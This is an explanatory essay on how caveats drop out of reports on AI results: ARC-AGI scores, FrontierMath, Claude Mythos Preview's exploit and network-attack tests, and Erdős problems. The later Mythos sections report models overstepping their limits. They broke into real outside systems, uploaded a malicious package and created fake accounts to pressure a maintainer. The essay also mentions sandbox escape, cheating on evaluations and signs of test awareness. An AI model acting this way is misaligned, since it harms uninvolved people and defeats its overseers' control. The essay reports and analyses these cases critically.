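ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), often described as the ability to learn and do whatever people can. Language models had made little progress on the test in five years when OpenAI announced, on 20 December 2024, that an early version of o3 had scored 87.5%.

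Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, ran the test and put two scores in the first lines of its report. With limited computing power, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that are not public, at about $20 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. It worked through each puzzle 6 times in the cheaper setting and 1,024 times in the expensive one before choosing what to submit. This differs from pass@k because o3 had to pick its answers without being told which attempts were right.

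ARC Prize withheld the cost of the 87.5% score at OpenAI's request. Multiplying $20 by 172 gives about $3,400 per puzzle. In early 2025 ARC Prize revised its estimate to about $30,000, based on the price of another OpenAI model, and in December 2025 it used a figure of $4,500. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Anyone adding the cost to a headline therefore had to choose among estimates that differed by up to a factor of about nine.

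OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was not cheating, because the training set exists for that purpose and its puzzles differ from the test puzzles. But most systems in earlier comparisons had not been trained this way, and ARC Prize said it had not tested a version of o3 without the training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. OpenAI's chart marked the result with only the word "tuned".

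The comparison with people was also unclear, because "human level" could refer to either of two groups. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the test's private puzzles, which would put o3 behind. In H-ARC, a larger study, members of the public recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, on which o3 scored 83% even in its cheaper setting.

Chollet wrote in the report that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy puzzles. A New Scientist headline included that caveat after saying that o3 had aced the test. The caveats about computing power and training were harder to fit into a headline.

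The caveats turned out to matter to customers, who could not buy the system that had scored 87.5% in December. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it told ARC Prize that this was a different model, which used less computing power than the one tested in December and had not been trained on the puzzles. The released model scored 53% at its medium setting.

The caveat about cost is now out of date, and it would be misleading to say that AI still needs thousands of dollars to solve such a puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5%, for under $12 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists exactly 87.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model released in August 2026, and 98.5% for several of the latest large models.

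### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

At the same launch, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had introduced a month before. No earlier system had scored above 2%. Epoch AI kept the problems private so that models could not learn the answers from the internet.

OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. On the day of the launch, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 an anonymous contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems had not known about this support. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the group should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch. The two organisations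 had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems or solutions. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

This evidence does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a developer can benefit from access in less direct ways, such as by learning which kinds of problem to train the model on. The missing caveat was that the company reporting the score owned the exam. Readers in December could have learned this only from the acknowledgements in a revised paper.

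In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3 and measured about 10%. It said the difference from 25% might have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better test setup, and the two tests used different selections of problems. The released model was also weaker on ARC-AGI-1 than the one OpenAI had announced, so the drop may have had a cause other than the access.

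By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest group of problems, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI later changed the Claude figure twice, but the lowest figure it gave was 78%. OpenAI's access to the benchmark cannot easily explain a high score by another company's model, so the dispute no longer gives much reason to doubt that AI can solve problems of this kind, though it is still a reason to ask who paid for a benchmark.

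### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Unlike the problems with o3, this difference was no surprise, because OpenAI and ARC Prize had been discussing it publicly since July.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares how many actions a system needs with how many people needed, so a system can complete a game and still lose points for taking extra actions. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but this does not mean that an average person scores 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from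 ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

OpenAI published that post on 29 July because it was puzzled by its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the official test. It found two causes in the test setup. The model writes out private reasoning before it acts, but the setup deleted this reasoning after every move, leaving only the past moves and some brief notes. The setup also cut off the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much output.

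The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported the two settings clearly but omitted that the scores it compared came from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while the official scores, 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, came from games that are not public. The public games appear to be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them with the standard setup. The settings therefore roughly tripled its score, but a reader of the article would think they had multiplied it by five.

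### GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%

ARC Prize responded by testing OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways, and published the results on 3 September 2026, the day of the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores in its first sentence and has a table for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
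| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". Its results table placed the 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI did not mention in the footnote that those two scores came from the standard setup. Chan had found the same fault in the GPT-4o announcement two years earlier. The fault is harder to excuse here because OpenAI had argued in July that the standard setup treated GPT-5.6 Sol unfairly, but then used Sol's score from that setup to show how much Astra had improved.

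A smaller caveat is that OpenAI's scores are, as it states, the highest at any level of reasoning effort. The choice of level hardly matters with the adapted setup, where the worst is only about three points behind the best, but with the standard setup the reported score could be 17.5% or 62.7% depending on the level.

Even ARC Prize did not always mention the adapted setup. It used that setup to measure that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The body of its report mentions the setup, but the summary at the top does not, and neither does a quotation from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on OpenAI's page.

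Claims about Astra went well beyond puzzle games. *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had closed a press briefing with the words in its title. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals.

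Some writers reported both scores from the first day. The full headline of Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026), in the trade magazine R&D World, led with the lower score and added that a special adapter brought the model close to a perfect score. The programmer Simon Willison gave the 99.9% first, then the 62.7%, along with the cost of each and an explanation of the adapter. Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reproduced ARC Prize's post with both scores. Marcus was impressed but thought that success on the test did not prove AGI and that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

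The Next Web (TNW) compared 99.9% with 7.8% in its launch story and left out the test setups. It admitted this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. News outlets rarely describe their own lost caveats so plainly. The article suggests that this caveat was lost because OpenAI's table already showed the misleading pair of numbers side by side.

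The correction's headline errs in the opposite direction by overstating the effect of the two settings. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same settings in July and scored only 38.3%, on games that seem easier. The settings alone could not have produced 99.9%, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from the model.

TNW also described an investigation by Fortune, which compared saved copies of OpenAI's post and found that five figures had changed after publication. The draft OpenAI sent to reporters gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. This matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced it with the slightly higher score from two effort levels away. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that such figures often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what changed when they revise one. If they don't, two reporters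 can accurately quote different versions of the same announcement and report different scores.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%

By November the adapted setup was normal for the largest models. ARC Prize had promised to publish both scores, and its statement on GPT-6.2 Astra gave the 100% and the 70.3%. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted that statement. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, also reported both scores and said in its opening summary that the 100% came "only with a special test setup".

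Elsewhere the lower number was easy to miss. The headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gave Brazilian readers the 100% without mentioning the setup. Its caveat, that users were reporting faults, concerns everyday use and not the test. On ARC Prize's own site, the *Results* table lists GPT-6.2's 100.00% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78%. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a score may come from either setup, so anyone who copies two numbers from the column can repeat OpenAI's September comparison without knowing it.

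OpenAI itself had less reason to advertise the result by then. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as "a new standard for professional work", and ARC-AGI-3 is not among the tests that Mowshowitz lists from its main graphs. Mowshowitz commented that the benchmark "continues to exist, I suppose", and was more concerned that the model solved extremely hard problems while misjudging what its users wanted, a weakness that neither a score of 70.3% nor one of 100% would show.

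### Is an adapted setup fair?

One argument for the adapted setup is that it better reflects how people use these models. OpenAI trains them to keep their reasoning during a long task, and its products let them do so. A test that deletes the reasoning after every move measures the model under conditions its users would rarely see. The two settings also contain no hints about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects setups that were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

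The comparison with people also favors letting a model keep its reasoning, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. Other aids would make the comparison less equal. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools. ARC Prize warned against comparing that result with those of its human testers, who had no such help.

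ARC Prize still keeps the standard setup because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve each game and has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with. In the adapted setup, outsiders cannot read the reasoning that passes from one move to the next, and each company supplies its own method. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost.

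It is also hard to separate general settings from special tools. The Strands Agents team, which develops an open-source toolkit, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their setup, compared with its official 30.16%. They say the toolkit is a production tool, not one made for the games. But they are promoting it, and their score is comparable with the official one only if both used the same games. If the score holds up, a model that looked far behind Astra in September's table could already complete every level with better memory and tools.

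Part of the disagreement is about what the test is meant to measure, which many benchmarks leave unclear. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Oxford Internet Institute and partner institutions, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many of the benchmarks aimed to measure broad abilities such as reasoning without an agreed definition, and only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. ARC Prize defines its goal as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but this definition does not settle whether a model's memory is part of the system or part of its equipment.

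For someone who wants to know what a customer can do with Astra, the adapted score is the better guide, since the settings are on sale with the model. It is a poor guide to progress since July unless the older model gets the same settings. And for choosing between companies, the setup can decide the winner:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
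| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores come from Faisal, and Claude's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's results table. That score differs from Claude's standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapter. The three models score within three points of one another with adapted setups, and OpenAI's is first. On the standard setup, the highest and lowest scores are more than 30 points apart, and Anthropic's model leads OpenAI's by 11.

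## Case history: the cyberattack tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that make software insecure) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair important software first. Few other people could try the model, so the public debate relied on a handful of test results.

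### The Firefox test

The most disputed result came from a test on the Firefox web browser. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped find flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then built a test from these flaws. Mythos Preview was given 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered, and had to develop an exploit that could copy a secret that ordinary web code cannot reach. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all.

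Anthropic used a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but without the browser's sandbox or other layers of defence. The sandbox is a closed-off environment where Firefox runs web pages, which limits the damage if an attacker takes over one part of the program. An attacker with a working exploit from this test would still have to get past these defences to harm someone using Firefox.

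Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 of the 250 trials, or 72.4%, and gained partial control in another 29. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. It repeated the test without the crashes from those two bugs, and the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

### What the two percentages measure

The 72.4% is the share of trials that ended in a working exploit when the model could choose among many flaws, two of which suited it especially well. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of Firefox's flaws that the model can exploit. Anthropic counted only four distinct bugs that the model exploited, so the 250 trials were closer to many repetitions of one task than to 250 different tasks. They show that Mythos Preview could very reliably find the weakest point and attack it. The 4.4% is a better guide to how it performs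 when the easiest targets are gone.

Neither figure is the real success rate. The 4.4% understates the danger to someone whose browser still has all the bugs, because an attacker needs only one usable bug and would choose the easiest. But Mozilla had already fixed the bugs, so the 72.4% does not measure the danger to someone with an up-to-date browser. Mythos Preview beat the older models in both versions of the test. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the bugs, and not reliably. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better without the two bugs. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few of its attempts, is that the model recognised the two bugs as promising but wasted its effort on them.

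Another test gives a much lower success rate for what may be a more worrying result. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the model, describes running it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It took complete control of ten fully patched programs, a success rate of about 0.14%. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never did this. The figures 72%, 4% and 0.14% are all success rates for the same model at attacking software, but only the lowest involves fully patched software.

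### How the 72% lost its conditions

Anthropic's system card mentions the missing sandbox in the paragraph that describes the test's design. Carlini and colleagues, whose post appeared the same day, put it in a footnote. Their main text compares Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits with two for Opus 4.6 "out of several hundred attempts". It does not give the number of trials for Mythos Preview, or mention at that point that nearly all of the 181 used the same two bugs.

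The same post handles a caveat about cost much better, placing it right after the figure it qualifies. One run that cost under $50 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues add that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also turned up several dozen other findings.

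Two days after the announcement, Wiblin (2026) summarised 303 pages of Anthropic's documents in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a 21-minute episode for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation particularly concerned with risks from AI. Wiblin said that Opus 4.6 could turn a bug it had identified in Firefox into something really harmful 1% of the time, and that "Mythos could do it 72% of the time". The episode did not mention the missing defences, the repairs or the two bugs. Its wording also makes the 72% sound like a share of bugs, and suggests that Mythos Preview found the Firefox bugs itself, when it had started from bugs that Opus 4.6 had found.

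Wiblin also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. An outside partner ran that test, and Anthropic warns that the result applies to small networks with weak security, such as those with no active defences and little monitoring. Wiblin left out this caveat and went further than Anthropic, suggesting that the model could "probably break out of whatever software box we try to put it in". According to the system card, an early version did escape from a test environment after a simulated user told it to try, as Wiblin recounted. But Wiblin omitted the system card's finding that, in a harder test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox.

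Wiblin did discuss other caveats at length. He spent much of the episode on reasons to doubt Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview was its best-behaved model so far, including signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Those caveats make the model seem more dangerous, while the ones that dropped out of the discussion of hacking make it seem less so. One episode is not enough evidence to explain the difference, but a speaker who is trying to convey alarm may find caveats that add to it easier to remember.

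### The objection and the replies

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, called Wiblin's statement "selective and misleading". It restored the missing conditions and the 4.4%, and asked whether the bugs might have been in the model's training data. The post accepted that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but said that commentators should treat a lab's documents as advertising. As further evidence of hype, it said that an independent analysis had found many of the same vulnerabilities using much smaller models.

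A reply pointed out that this last claim had lost its own caveats. The analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding bugs and benefits if customers believe that the tools around a model matter more than the model. AISLE had given the small models selected pieces of code, so they did not have to search whole programs, and it had not reported how often the models raised false alarms. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, another post on the forum, adds that AISLE asked the models to reason about exploits but did not test whether they could build them. AISLE had acknowledged that building working exploits might take a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

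Other sceptics reported the limits of the Firefox test more faithfully than Wiblin had. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* repeated Philo Groves's observation that the attack built on Opus 4.6's discoveries and required common security features to be off. This suggests that the same writer can take more care with caveats that support their case than with those that weaken it.

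The argument on the forum continued for months and became better informed. AISLE published a simple system that rediscovered one of Mythos Preview's findings without hints about where to look. Commenters also compared results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl. AISLE's founder, who declared an interest, wrote that the company later found six more that Mythos Preview had missed. One commenter who had argued that Anthropic's tools and spending explained most of Mythos Preview's results eventually admitted overstating the case and said everyone seemed to agree that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

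### The simulated company network

The first detailed public results from outside Anthropic came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to take over the whole network in a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the chain, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

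Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older model's average. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60%.

AISI listed several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

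Another limit made the model look weaker. AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get better results.

### How outlets reported the missing defenders

Technology news sites covered the same post very differently. The Decoder included the caveat in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The article's summary and main text both add that the network had no active defenders and that the test could not show how the model would do against better security.

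Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* also gives the conditions in full and quotes AISI's "cannot say for sure". But its second paragraph says AISI found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network, so the article reported an open question as a negative finding. A security manager who read only that paragraph might feel safer than the evidence justified.

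Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* kept the three successes in ten and said that AISI had given the model instructions and network access under "controlled conditions". It also reported that the model improved with more computing resources, a caveat that makes the model look stronger. It left out the missing defenders and the lack of any penalty for triggering alerts, which make the test look easier. AISI did not use the word "unprecedented" in its post, although the headline puts it in quotation marks.

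In the headline of *Frontier AI Can't Hack Corporate Networks?*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, Skila AI wrote that Mythos "Just Did It in 20 Hours". Twenty hours is AISI's estimate of how long human experts would need, not the time the model took. The post's first lines attribute the figure correctly, so the mistake is confined to the headline, as was the one in the AI-generated summary of Google DeepMind's factory trial.

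### The May retest and a harder network

The results were soon out of date. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. In April, AISI had rightly warned readers not to conclude too much from the failure on Cooling Tower, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial equipment.

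The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence on its own. Two systems that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first success on Cooling Tower and results from other tests strengthen the case for a real improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the newer version well ahead of the early one.

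Epoch AI also identified a caveat missing from AISI's April post: AISI had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one on 7 April. Readers who judged the partners' model by AISI's results therefore underestimated it, and journalists could not have known this from AISI's text. The omission also affected comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was right about the version AISI had tested, since GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but Epoch AI's analysis puts the partners' version clearly ahead.

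The caveat about defences still applied in May, when AISI described both networks as undefended, but this time The Decoder did not state it. The full headline of its article, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, says that the model cleared "all" of the agency's simulations, of which there were two. The article only hints at the missing defences, by mentioning that AISI was building harder tests with active ones.

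By December, part of the caveat no longer applied to later models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. It also does not show how Mythos Preview would have performed. But a writer who still says that AI can take over only weakly defended test networks is repeating an outdated caveat from April.

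In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason for caution about such scores. A model that cheats may reach the goal without the skill the test is supposed to measure, so evaluators have to examine how it succeeded as well as how often.

### Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities

Mozilla's own use of Mythos Preview avoided two limits of the Firefox test, because Mozilla was looking for unknown flaws in its current code. In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found while testing the model, more than ten times the number it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148.

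Some readers saw that the public list of security fixes in Firefox 150 credited Claude only three times, and asked what had happened to the rest of the 271 bugs Mozilla had counted. The two numbers do not necessarily conflict, because Mozilla often groups many bugs that its own staff have found under a single entry. But outsiders cannot confirm the 271 from the list, so they have to rely on Mozilla's count. Mozilla had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate it, since every bug was a fault in its own product.

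The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less reliable than the count itself. Mozilla may have searched more code the second time, spent more on computing or used better tools with the model. It is also unclear whether both totals covered the same kinds of bug. OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 had the same weakness.

The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos Preview had 50 categories of crash to work with and exploited four bugs. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws, but that the model had not found any entirely new type of flaw.

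A wider count by Epoch AI has a similar weakness. It found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The rise coincides with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

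### Break-ins to real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models access to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal their actions in these four cases.

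Separately, AISI (2026) discovered in July that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

These incidents are strong evidence that such abilities are not limited to simplified tests, but much weaker evidence about the caveats from April. Mythos 5 is a later model, though Anthropic described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. A list of successful break-ins also omits failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. And a break-in shows that the model could defeat an alert security team only if the target had one.

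### Was it marketing?

Many critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to promote itself. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggested that, before selling shares to the public, the company was building excitement for a model that might not be ready to release. Other critics, whose views The Decoder summarised in April, thought that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. They also recalled that OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in 2019. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that the model was probably not as bad as people were saying, and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought it "smells overhyped".

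The harshest version came from the security blog flyingpenguin. *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that only seven of the system card's nearly 250 pages dealt with security, and called the security story "ALL marketing". The page count is a poor measure, since Anthropic published most of the technical detail in the separate post by Carlini and colleagues. But the blog was right that outsiders could check very little. Software owners had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities when Anthropic made its announcement, and publishing the others would have been irresponsible.

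Anthropic partly answered this by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished reports. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document would produce a different code. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can check that the company already had it in April. As Carlini and colleagues admit, this does not prove that the report contains anything of value. But bluffing would be risky, because people will notice if the reports never appear or turn out to be worthless.

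Defenders of Anthropic replied that companies do not usually advertise by publishing long accounts of their product's faults. This is a weak argument, since customers who read that a product is dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. The company's motives are hard to establish and matter less than they seem to, because a claim that helps a company raise money can still be true. Results from people outside the company are more useful than guesses about its motives.

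Most of these support Anthropic's claims about exploits. Epoch AI estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks it used mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. Cloudflare, an internet company that took part in Project Glasswing, found that other leading models discovered many of the same bugs but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack. Cloudflare's finding is consistent with the Firefox test, whether or not the two easiest bugs are included.

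The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is more mixed. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and called it "a major advance". The model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But XBOW found that customers could often get equal or better results for less money by giving GPT-5.5 more time. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems in curl than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

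The sceptics' best evidence therefore casts doubt on how far ahead Mythos Preview was, but does little to show that the danger was invented. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* makes this point about AISLE's results. If cheaper models can also find serious vulnerabilities given enough computing power and good tools, Anthropic's model is less special, but attackers have more models to choose from.

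## Case histories: mathematical results

A correct proof stays correct however many attempts it took, and a computer can check every step. Several caveats that matter for test scores therefore matter less in mathematics. But reports of a correct proof can still mislead readers about what exactly the AI system proved, whether someone had already proved it, and how much people helped.

### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

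The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and offered cash for solutions to some of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website, which labels each one open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, and that all had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both statements. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's claim.

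On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil left out Sellke's word "listed", which had hinted at this. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025), and Weil deleted the post.

Anyone who followed Bloom's site could have guessed that some of the problems it listed as open had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the site changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. In some of these cases, someone had only rediscovered or checked a proof that was years old.

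Bloom's correction came so quickly that many news reports covered it together with the claim. In one of them, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) went too far in the other direction, writing that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references that he, an expert who maintained the list, did not know about. That is useful work, and Weil, not the model, presented the old solutions as new.

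### What AI has solved on the site since

Two months later, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made the same mistake, though they worded their claim more carefully. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that they had obtained from a language model, and wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" nobody had solved the problem before. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it in 1977. Barreto then asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly before announcing anything.

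By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to examine 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Unlike Weil, it reported the two numbers separately.

In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 open problems at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". If this means the cost of attempting each problem, each success cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $12,000 at $300 per attempt.

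OpenAI announced a more important result on 20 May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat surface. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to his conjectured answer, which mathematicians had generally believed. The company published the proof together with comments from nine leading mathematicians, a much safer way to announce a result than Weil's post. Bloom, one of the nine, emphasised the human role in "discussing, digesting, and improving this proof" in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but had "executed like an amazing mathematician".

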